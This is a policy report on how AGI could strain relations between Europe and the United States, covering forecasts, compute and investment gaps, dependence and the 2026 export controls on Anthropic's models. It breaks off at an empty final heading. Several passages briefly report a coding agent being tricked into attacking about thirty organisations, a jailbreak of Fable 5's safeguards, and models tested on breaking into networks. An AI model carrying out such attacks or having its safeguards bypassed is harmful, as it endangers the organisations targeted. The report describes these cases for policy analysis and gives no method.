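# How AGI could divide Europe and the United States: incentives, sources of friction and precedents

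## What AGI is and where Europe and the United States stand

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. American companies build most of the systems that come closest to it. The European Union, the largest trading partner of the United States, mostly buys those systems and writes rules for them. As AI does more of the work in an economy, that economy depends more on who supplies the AI and on what terms.

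### A disputed term

The definition above comes from *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND Europe, the European arm of an American policy research institute. OpenAI instead defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which arguably includes physical labour. Google DeepMind prefers a scale of levels to a single threshold. Some people think AGI may already exist and others think it is decades away, but without a shared definition it is hard to say what they disagree about.

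Negele and colleagues rank the competing definitions of AGI by how much AI must be able to do. Under the least demanding definition, AI must only match humans at AI research. The second requires it to match them at all scientific work that isn't physical, the third at all cognitive work, and the fourth at all work, including physical work. AI may reach these milestones in roughly that order, because AI research has clear measures of success and plenty of machine-readable data, while much office work relies on knowledge that nobody has written down. An American official using the first definition and a European official using the third could disagree about whether the same system is AGI.

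The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, a much broader category than AGI. This includes any model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, even if it is far from being AGI.

### When AGI might arrive

Negele and colleagues consider it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They reviewed existing forecasts and found no shortage of compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models), data or new ideas that would clearly stop progress before AGI is reached. The forecasts varied considerably. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 25 per cent chance of human-level AI by the early 2030s and 50 per cent by the 2040s. In 2020, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put AGI about 50 years away; by late 2024, they gave it even odds of arriving by 2031. There are also serious arguments for a later date,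 above all that AGI may require several conceptual breakthroughs that nobody has made yet.

That review stopped in November 2025, and a year later some forecasters expect AGI much sooner. The AI Futures Project, a small group best known for its "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The first milestone is the least demanding on the RAND list, but the second goes well beyond RAND's own definition, so a looser definition of AGI does not explain the gap. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at a single laboratory, which is limited support for such a large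 claim. The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026.

European leaders have also shortened their timelines. Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission, the EU's executive, said in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year".

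Which of these dates is right matters more to Europe than to the United States, because approval for a new data centre in the EU takes about 48 months on average. If the November forecasters are right, Europe will have roughly the same computers and companies when AGI arrives as it has today, but if AGI arrives within the RAND window, what Europe builds in the next few years can still affect its position.

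### The AI supply chain

The chain begins with the machines that make chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced ones, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The research group Epoch AI tracks three critical components of finished chips: the silicon wafers that hold the processors, the packaging that joins processors to memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself, in which South Korean companies lead. Several stages of this chain are chokepoints, meaning they have so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off.

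Developers need data centres to train a model and then to run it for customers. Training means adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Developers often keep them and sell access to the model over the internet. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, developers released 45 this way. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models.

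Users are the last link in the supply chain, and Europe has many of them. Surveys of adoption are hard to compare. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 13.5 per cent of EU firms used AI in 2024, while a McKinsey survey found that 80 per cent of European respondents used it in at least one business function, against 82 per cent in North America. Usage data from Anthropic, which cover only its own customers, suggest a clearer American lead. The EU is still a large market, with about 440 million consumers and 17 per cent of the world's GDP. Europe is strong at the two ends of the chain, as a maker of chipmaking machines and as a market, while the United States dominates most of the stages between them, except chip manufacturing.

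### Resources on each side

| Resource | United States | Europe | Source and year of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of measured AI compute | about 75% | nearly 5% (EU) | Negele and colleagues, 2025 |
| Notable AI models released | 50 | 2 (one French, one British) | Stanford HAI, 2025 |
| Private investment in AI companies | $285.9 billion | $20.9 billion (includes the UK) | Stanford HAI, 2025 |
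| Industrial electricity price (US = 100) | 100 | 258 (EU) | Negele and colleagues, 2023 |
| Top AI researchers, by place of work | a majority | 8% in continental Europe, 8% in the UK | Negele and colleagues, 2022 |

The compute figures need the most caution. Negele and colleagues, who give China 14 per cent, took them from the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). That dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers and includes government machines more fully than private ones. Since many of Europe's large machines are public, the figures may, if anything, overstate Europe's share.

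Estimates from 2026 use other methods and reach similar figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) measures electrical capacity instead. It identifies 13.8 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2024, of which the United States had 67 per cent. The American share would rise to 73 per cent in 2030 if companies build what they have announced. An American share between two thirds and three quarters therefore seems well supported.

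There is much less evidence for Europe's share. *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project Europe 2031, assumes a starting share of roughly 5 per cent in 2026, counting Britain and Norway as part of Europe. It projects that European capacity will grow about tenfold, from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, but that Europe's share will still be only slightly above 5 per cent because the rest of the world is adding capacity too.

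Except for Epoch AI's ownership data, these figures are based on where the chips are located. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so some of the compute in Europe is American-owned.

Counting notable models is a crude test, since Epoch AI selects them by hand for record results, citations or historical significance. A stricter test gives the same result. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) borrows a threshold from Californian law, 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, and finds no developer headquartered in the EU above it. Even Mistral, the French company that leads European AI development, falls below it. The paper concludes that the EU has to govern models from companies "it cannot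 license or tax". That slightly overstates the problem, because the EU's leverage over these companies starts with its market, where it can set conditions for selling and member states can tax the sales.

In late 2025, Negele and colleagues estimated that Mistral's best model was 6 to 12 months behind the leading models. Even a gap of this size can matter commercially, because customers tend to pay for the best model available. Stanford HAI reports annualised revenue of $25 billion for OpenAI and $400 million for Mistral around the turn of 2026.

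Investment is even more lopsided, and the gap is growing. Private investment in American AI companies rose 160 per cent in 2025, against 7 per cent in Europe. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round, nearly twice what all of Europe's AI companies raised in the year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, puts venture capital for the 27 EU members alone at $15.8 billion, or 6 per cent of the world total, against $194 billion for the United States. The two sources differ widely on Britain ($5.9 billion and $13.8 billion), so the exact amounts are uncertain, but the ratio of more than ten to one does not depend on them.

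The electricity figure dates from 2023, when European prices still reflected the loss of Russian gas after the invasion of Ukraine, and the gap may be different today. Some of the disadvantage is structural, however. Europe imports much of its fuel, and its national grids have bottlenecks at the borders, which makes it harder to find a site for a very large data centre.

Europe compares best with the United States on talent. The table's figure for researchers covers only a small elite who publish at the most selective conferences, and many Europeans in that group work for American organisations. A wider count is more favourable to Europe. Stanford HAI counted about 220,000 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025 and about 120,000 across eight EU countries, including 48,500 in Germany. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has also fallen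 by 89 per cent since 2017, most steeply in the last year. Europe does not obviously lack the people to build frontier models, but it does lack the computers and money that would give the best of them a reason to stay.

### Who decides

Europe's resources belong to 27 countries, and the EU can use some of them far more easily than others. On trade, which is a Union power, the Commission negotiates for all members, and the Council, where national ministers vote, can usually act by qualified majority (at least 55 per cent of member states with at least 65 per cent of the population). EU governments pass AI regulation under the same voting rule. The EU can therefore adopt a common tariff or AI law even if a few governments object.

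EU law provides a common list of dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses, but national authorities issue the export licences. The Dutch government therefore decides what ASML may ship. Tax and foreign policy require unanimity, so a single government can block an EU-wide tax incentive for AI talent or a joint diplomatic position. Hungary, for example, vetoed an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine, forcing the other member states to find another way to fund it. National security also remains the responsibility of member states, and the EU AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, has no mandate for it.

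In the United States, the executive branch holds most of the relevant powers. The Commerce Department writes and enforces export controls on chips and other dual-use technology. The State Department licenses arms exports and conducts diplomacy, including persuading allies to match American controls. The US Trade Representative, an official in the President's own office, handles trade agreements and runs investigations under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs against foreign practices the office judges unfair to American commerce. The Constitution gives Congress the power over tariffs and foreign trade, but Congress has handed much of it to the President by statute. Congress can take that power back, attach conditions to it or pass its own AI laws.

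The United States can therefore move faster. The Commerce Department can change an export control by publishing a new rule, whereas a European response involving licences, taxes or foreign policy may need every member state to agree. American policy is also harder to rely on, because the next administration can withdraw the rule just as easily.

*The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026) found that the existing channels between Europe and the United States handle dialogue, research collaboration and market access reasonably well, but they have not produced a durable partnership on AI. The main frictions concern European access to American frontier models, control over chips and the machines that make them, the rules American AI companies must follow in Europe, and the tariffs Washington may impose in response to those rules. The two sides also disagree about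 how far Europe should go in building its own AI and how fast anyone should build AGI.

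## Why economic and security incentives differ

On present trends, the United States will develop AGI and the EU will buy it. The United States would then collect the profits and could decide who else may use the technology. The EU may also become much richer, but it would pay part of that gain to American suppliers, whose government could cut off its access. Even friendly governments would therefore want different things from AGI.

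### AGI-makers and AGI-takers

Negele and colleagues describe a world of AGI-makers and AGI-takers. Makers could influence growth in other countries by choosing who gets their systems and on what terms. Takers would need those systems for growth, so they would find it hard to refuse the makers' demands. The British government already says it wants Britain to be an "AI maker, not an AI taker".

Makers would also have an advantage in tax revenue. If AI can do most jobs more cheaply than people, wages may collapse and income may shift to the owners of compute, models and data. American workers would be no safer from this than European ones, but most of the owners are American companies, so the US government could tax their profits to replace lost taxes on wages. European governments rely heavily on income tax and social security contributions, and would have much less to replace them with.

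In a hypothetical example, a European insurer spends €100 on staff, of which the state receives €40. The insurer then replaces them with an American AI service that does the same work for €30. Even if it keeps the whole €70 saving as profit and pays 25 per cent tax on it, the state receives only €17.50, and the €30 goes to the United States. Tax revenue recovers if the former staff find other work, as most people have after earlier waves of automation, but that is less certain with AGI, which could also do many of the new jobs.

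Takers have some protection. Their governments can slow automation, although this also slows growth. Competition between developers also helps, because buyers keep most of the gain if several companies sell similar models at low prices. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a leaked 2023 Google memo which argued that frontier developers have "no moat", meaning that nothing fundamental stops a rival from overtaking them. However, most of the leading competitors are American and must obey the same export controls. Competition can therefore keep prices low for European customers without protecting them from the US government.

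### How large the gains could be

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add a total of only 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years, as MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports. That is less than 0.2 per cent a year. His method multiplies four quantities, including the average productivity gain on tasks where people use AI, which he set at 27 per cent based on early studies of call-centre workers and writing tasks.

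*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies the same method to newer data. In its experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, the gain was about three times as large, and each year of progress in frontier models reduced the time per task by 8 per cent. This gives productivity growth of about 20 per cent over a decade. Much of the difference between low and middle estimates may therefore come from the age of the models researchers tested. According to a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu acknowledged in an October 2026 interview that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, but maintained that businesses were still slow to adopt them in production.

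Forecasts of growth above 10 per cent a year depend on the stronger assumption that AI replaces human workers instead of helping them. The number of available workers limits growth today. If machines could do everything people do at a lower cost, a company could expand its workforce by buying more computers, and AI researchers could keep improving the machines. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several such scenarios. The highest growth forecast comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggests 30 per cent a year or more by the end of the decade.

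| Estimate | Output after ten years, compared with 2% annual growth without AI | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 1.1–1.6% higher | AI gives modest help with a limited share of tasks |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% higher | Businesses adopt AI widely |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | about 20% higher | Models keep improving and jobs stay much the same |
| 10% growth a year | 2.1 times as large | AI can replace most human labour |
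| Aschenbrenner, 30% growth a year | 11 times as large | AI also speeds up its own development |

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) traces the disagreement to different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how quickly it spreads and whether it speeds up innovation. Bottlenecks are especially important. If AI does nine tenths of a job instantly but a person must still do the rest, the job gets only ten times faster, however good the AI becomes.

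Economists as a group expect something closer to the low end. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with good records and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected US GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent in typical official and private forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress and thought it could bring major increases in both growth and inequality.

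If Acemoglu is right, a Europe with no access to AI would be at most 1.6 per cent poorer after ten years, and using weaker models could reduce that loss. That would justify complaints and perhaps a trade case, but hardly a break with an ally. But if access to AGI means growing at 10 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent, then of two economies that start out equal, the one with access would be about twice as large after a decade. Access would then be worth large concessions on almost anything else. Low growth estimates therefore imply less economic friction, but they don't remove the security problem, because a model that adds little to GDP may still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

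### What each side wants for its security

Under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, the US government has treated leadership in AI as a matter of national security. Trump's AI Action Plan describes "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and the main rival is China.

Part of the reason is military. AI could help armies control large numbers of cheap drones, confuse an enemy with decoys and develop new weapons faster. Some analysts think AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage. They compare it to the Gulf War of 1991, when a technologically superior coalition quickly defeated the world's fourth-largest army. Critics reply that the Iraqi army also suffered from poor training and low morale, and Negele and colleagues note that few inventions in history have suddenly changed the military balance. But even a modest chance that AGI would be decisive gives the US government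 a strong reason to want it before China has it.

American officials also want to control who obtains dangerous capabilities. Software that helps biologists design medicines might also help terrorists design a pathogen, and a model that finds flaws in computer code is useful to both attackers and defenders. Each additional foreign customer adds a risk of misuse, and storing the model's weights in foreign data centres gives spies more places to steal them from. An official responsible for preventing misuse and theft sees a small risk and no obvious benefit in letting a bank in Frankfurt use the newest model.

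European governments want the same capabilities, largely to defend themselves. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has stretched their armed forces and arms industries, and AI could help them do more with limited resources. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI is also becoming part of cyber defence. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

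A test in July 2026 suggests what a European defender would lose by using a weaker model. British and American government evaluators gave several models a simulated corporate network to break into, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest American models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to use, succeeded in one out of ten. A company that can't use the best models to find weaknesses in its own systems may face attackers who are using them. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, so they see the loss of access more as a serious future danger than an immediate one.

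Europe also relies on American troops and nuclear weapons for protection, so the government that might withhold AI is the same one that would help to defend Poland or Estonia. European leaders can welcome an American lead over China because it makes their protector stronger, and still object when the United States keeps the technology from them. They also have to consider whether a dispute over AI would weaken the American commitment to their defence.

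The Trump administration increasingly judges its allies by how much they help the United States win the AI race, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. European countries help because they control parts of the supply chain, but their regulations also make them an obstacle, and their own AI companies make them competitors.

### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks can help some countries coerce others. These networks tend to develop hubs, which are far better connected than everything else. Most banks, for example, send international payment instructions through the same messaging system. A government with legal authority over a hub can use it against countries that have nothing comparable to threaten in return. The paper challenges a long-standing argument among economists and political scientists that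 trade makes countries less likely to coerce each other, because each would suffer if the trade stopped.

A government can use a hub in an international network against other countries in two ways. It can collect information that passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Both require legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let the government use that authority. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could collect information from the internet without its allies' consent because it had authority over the most important companies. But it had no domestic institutions for demanding that those companies cut other countries off. In financial messaging, it could do both as long as its allies agreed.

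When Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, he reimposed sanctions that applied to foreign companies as well as American ones. European governments opposed the decision, but their companies needed access to the American financial system. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, complained that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

Frontier AI fits this theory well. A few American companies run the leading models, and their customers' questions, documents and code pass through servers that those companies control. This creates an opportunity to collect information, even if no one takes it. Export controls give the US government the legal means to cut customers off, which it lacked in Farrell and Newman's internet case.

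Europe could also apply pressure by withholding the chipmaking machines built by the Dutch company ASML. But existing chip factories would keep running for some time without new machines, while European companies could lose access to an American AI model within hours. Europe's measure would therefore take longer to have an effect, and its own companies might not be able to hold out that long.

### The hold-up problem

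Dependence can harm a customer even if the supplier never cuts off access, because the supplier gains the power to worsen the terms. This power is called hold-up. *States Held Hostage* (Carnegie, 2014) applies the idea to governments, which sometimes reject profitable investments because these would let another state extract political concessions. In 1976, for instance, Mexico and the United States discussed a gas pipeline that could have benefited both. According to Carnegie, Mexico feared that once the pipeline was built, the United States could threaten to import less gas or even seize the pipeline unless Mexico met its demands. The two countries did not reach an agreement at the time.

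A European company that rebuilds its business around an American model makes a similar investment. It redesigns its software, retrains its staff and may lay off the people who used to do the work. That investment is worth much less if the company loses access to the model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that relying fully on an American model is worth 100 a year to Europe, but that Europe loses 200 in any year when the United States cuts off access. Keeping an alternative ready would yield only 90 a year, because some of the work would go to a weaker model, and would cost 10 to maintain, leaving Europe with 80 a year whether or not there is a cut-off.

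If *p* is the yearly chance of a cut-off, relying on the American model is worth 100 − 200*p* on average. This is more than the alternative's 80 only if *p* is below (100 − 80)/200, or 10 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 2 per cent should rely on the American model, and one that puts it at 15 per cent should pay for the alternative. Two governments that agree about the technology could therefore choose differently because they disagree about American politics. Few people would now put the chance at zero, since US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide in June 2026.

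This calculation leaves out threats. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) defines a dominant country's power as the gap between what others get if they accept its demands and what they get if they refuse. In the example, a fully dependent Europe would accept any demand that cost it less than 200, while a Europe with an alternative would have no reason to accept any demand. The United States could therefore profit from Europe's dependence without ever cutting it off. If Europe accounts for such threats, it should start paying for an alternative even when the risk of a cut-off is well below 10 per cent.

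Individual companies have little reason to think this way. Each benefits from using the better model, but the added influence this gives a foreign government harms the whole country. This is a reason for European governments to subsidise alternatives that their own companies would not choose.

### How AGI changes the calculation

The threshold in the example is the yearly advantage of relying on the American model divided by the loss from a cut-off. AGI could increase both numbers, so the threshold could rise or fall.

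Suppose first that AI begins to improve itself quickly, so that a model a year behind the frontier is much less useful than the best one. Relying on the American model might then be worth 300 a year to Europe, and the alternative 200. If a cut-off would mean a loss of 500, the threshold rises to (300 − 200)/500, or 20 per cent. Europe should accept more risk than before, because it now gives up more by staying independent.

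But the loss from a cut-off might grow even faster. If banks and hospitals no longer employ anyone who can do the work that AI does, losing access could cost 2,000. With the same yearly advantage of 100, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. Timing probably matters. Soon after a breakthrough, companies still have their old staff and systems, so refusing the best model costs them more than losing it would. After years of automation the reverse may be true, and an alternative would take much longer to build.

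The chance of a cut-off would also rise as models become more capable. More capable models are more dangerous in the wrong hands and more useful as a means of pressure, and both give an American president more reason to restrict them. If AI is an ordinary technology, the threshold may stay near 10 per cent, but the sums involved will be small, so low growth estimates again imply weaker friction.

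Europe also has options between full dependence and full independence. Clayton and colleagues find that a country's power rises steeply as it approaches complete control of an input. Controlling 95 per cent of the supply gives much more power than controlling 85 per cent, because an extra 10 per cent available elsewhere can be enough for a medium-sized economy to get by. Their data concern finance and manufacturing, and the result may not hold for AI if the alternative models are much worse than the best ones. If it does hold, a fairly small European or open-weight sector could remove much of the American leverage.

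### What restrictions cost the United States

The US government also faces a trade-off. Restricting access can keep a dangerous model away from hostile users and give American negotiators something to bargain with. But American companies lose revenue, and the United States loses future influence over customers who switch to alternatives.

The lost revenue also affects security. Developers need enormous sums to train each new model, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that most of them have debt-to-income levels that few other industries would tolerate. European customers help pay for the American lead over China, so restrictions meant to protect that lead could weaken it by driving those customers away.

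Lost influence is harder to measure and may matter more. The US government wants its allies to build on American chips, cloud services and models, partly so that they don't build on Chinese ones. After the June restrictions, Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described the message to foreign customers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, these customers face a choice between models they could lose at any time and weaker open or domestic ones, and most of the open ones come from China.

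Clayton and colleagues explain why a dominant country might choose to limit its own power. In the simplest version of their model, every other country expects coercion and stops using the dominant country's services altogether, which leaves all of them worse off. If the dominant country can credibly promise restraint, others keep using its services, and it ends up with more power than before. A promise of continued access is hard to make credible, because a later president can break it.

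Restricting access reduces the risk of misuse immediately, while customers may take years to move elsewhere. Officials can therefore claim the security benefit while in office and leave most of the economic loss to their successors, so they will probably restrict access more than is good for the United States in the long run.

The US government might try to avoid the trade-off by selling allies a weaker version of each model. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different countries will receive different levels of capability. This would preserve much of the revenue, but it would also make Europe's second-class position permanent, and the customers who most need the best models would still look for another supplier.

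### Divisions within each side

European governments have different reasons to worry about dependence on the United States. France has its own nuclear weapons, so it needs American protection less, and it has Europe's leading AI developer, so it has more to gain from public spending on European AI. The Netherlands gains from open trade and has ASML to protect. Giambertoni points out that American-backed limits on ASML's sales to China reduce the revenue that pays for its research. The Dutch government therefore bears a direct cost of American policy that most other EU governments don't.

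Ireland hosts the European headquarters of many American technology companies, and a few of them pay a large share of its corporation tax. It benefits from American AI profits in a way other EU members do not, and would suffer if those companies moved activity home or if the EU taxed them more heavily. Poland and the Baltic states border Russia and want American soldiers on their territory. For them, even a small risk of losing that protection may outweigh any gain from technological independence.

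European countries also differ in their attitudes to China. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that Germany's AI research ties are strengthening with the United States and weakening with China, while those of France, Italy and the Netherlands are strengthening with both. Research ties are only a rough guide to government policy, but they suggest that some countries would lose more than others if the United States asked Europe to choose between it and China.

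These divisions give the United States a chance to bargain with individual members. They matter most in tax and foreign policy, where decisions must be unanimous.

American interests are divided as well. Developers want to sell their models abroad, while security officials have more reason to favour limits because they will get the blame if a foreign user misuses a model. Exporters in other industries also have a stake, since a dispute over AI could lead to European tariffs on American farm products and manufactured goods.

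The Trump administration has shifted between these positions. Within about a month in 2026, Trump delayed an order on voluntary reporting of new models because it might threaten the US lead over China, signed a narrower order that ruled out mandatory licensing, and then placed Anthropic's models under export controls. In a separate dispute with the company, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its tools, and two appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about that decision, according to the British magazine Prospect. An American developer and its European customers may be on the same side against the US government in disputes over access.

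### The case that shared interests matter more

The two sides arguably have much more in common than these conflicts suggest. Both would suffer if terrorists used AI to make biological weapons or if people lost control of powerful AI systems, and neither wants China to dominate the technology. They also need each other's products. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) emphasises that no participant in the AI supply chain is fully independent. Even the makers of chipmaking machines need specialised parts from other countries.

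Giambertoni examines four scenarios for AI, which differ in whether general or specialised models earn most of the money and in how open the best models are. In all four, the United States would benefit from working with Europe on compatible testing and standards and on a more resilient supply of chipmaking machines. Giambertoni describes European doubts about dependence as "neither irrational nor hostile", which implies that the United States could reduce them by changing how it treats its allies.

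This case is a strong argument against a complete break but a weaker reason to expect only mild friction, because countries with the same goal can still disagree about who bears the burden. Both sides are safer when fewer hostile groups have dangerous models, but if the United States makes its restrictions too broad, European users lose access while most of its own voters keep it. Trade in AI makes both sides richer, but most of the profits go to American companies.

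Carnegie's research suggests that enforceable rules can help. Joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) increased trade most between politically dissimilar states, because it made it harder for them to use trade to extract concessions. But WTO rules contain an exception for national security, the reason the US government gives for restricting AI models. Europe and the United States would therefore need a separate agreement on access to frontier AI. At the start of July 2026, an EU delegation was still working out the scope and frequency of a future technology dialogue.

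## American control over access to frontier models

Europe has no agreement with the United States on access to frontier AI, so in 2026 its access depended on decisions by American companies and officials. In April, Anthropic withheld its strongest model from almost everyone, including the EU's cybersecurity agency. In June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreigners access to two newer models, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide for two and a half weeks. Since then, the US government has had an informal say over when American developers release their best models.

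### The wait for Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. According to The Next Web (2026), its exploits worked on the first attempt in more than 83 per cent of cases. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. In the first month of this programme, called Project Glasswing, the model found over 10,000 previously unknown flaws.

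Some of the flaws were in systems that European banks and governments use every day, but no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to secure access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

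While the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

Commission officials arranged to meet Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Within days, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explained that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. The two sides then spent months negotiating what ENISA could do with it.

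At this stage, a private company chose who could use Mythos and started mostly with organisations in its own country. No government order kept the model from Europe.

### What happened on 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model as capable as Mythos but with safeguards that block most cybersecurity work. The company gave Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, only to some cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. American and British government evaluators tested Fable's safeguards before the launch.

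Three days later, on a Friday evening in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers that night.

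The letter came after Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, warned officials about a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) also mentions officials' concerns about unauthorised Chinese access.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that it made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which were all previously known and which other public models could also find. The New York Times later reported that some officials involved had come to see the document behind the alarm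 as misleading. This supports Anthropic's account, although the government has not published its evidence.

### How the order worked

Export control law normally applies to goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for dual-use products. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, immediately requiring a licence for a particular product, without first publishing a draft or inviting comments. It has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

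Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The first was a rule against helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used this power before.

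The order covered foreign staff inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If an engineer in San Francisco gives controlled technology to a French colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or US citizens. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the order could therefore have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

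The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably tell its customers' nationalities. For instance, an American company's foreign employees might have shared its account, and every answer they received could have put Anthropic in breach. Disabling the models for everyone was probably the only safe way to comply.

The department's authority to do this is doubtful. Fable's weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and customers only send questions and receive answers. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

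The government might reply that access can reveal the technology indirectly. In distillation, a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it gains some of the original's abilities without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review disputes this argument because the deemed export rule exempts finished software, even though programmers can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort. Rozenshtein considers a narrower argument, that particular answers could count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. That might justify blocking those answers, but Lutnick's letter applied to every use of the models, including harmless ones.

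An American company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the department withdrew it a week later. If courts accept the department's interpretation in a future case, a president could cut off foreign users of any online model with a single letter. If they reject it, the president would need a new law or a less direct method.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the order. Trump, Lutnick and the heads of the leading AI companies attended the G7 summit in Evian, France, that week, so European leaders could have raised the order with everyone involved. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, they did not discuss it and reached no firm conclusions. The White House and Anthropic began work on a way to judge how serious a flaw in a model is.

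On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his statement that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use. The US government and Anthropic had settled the matter without any formal role for European governments.

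### Reactions in Europe and America

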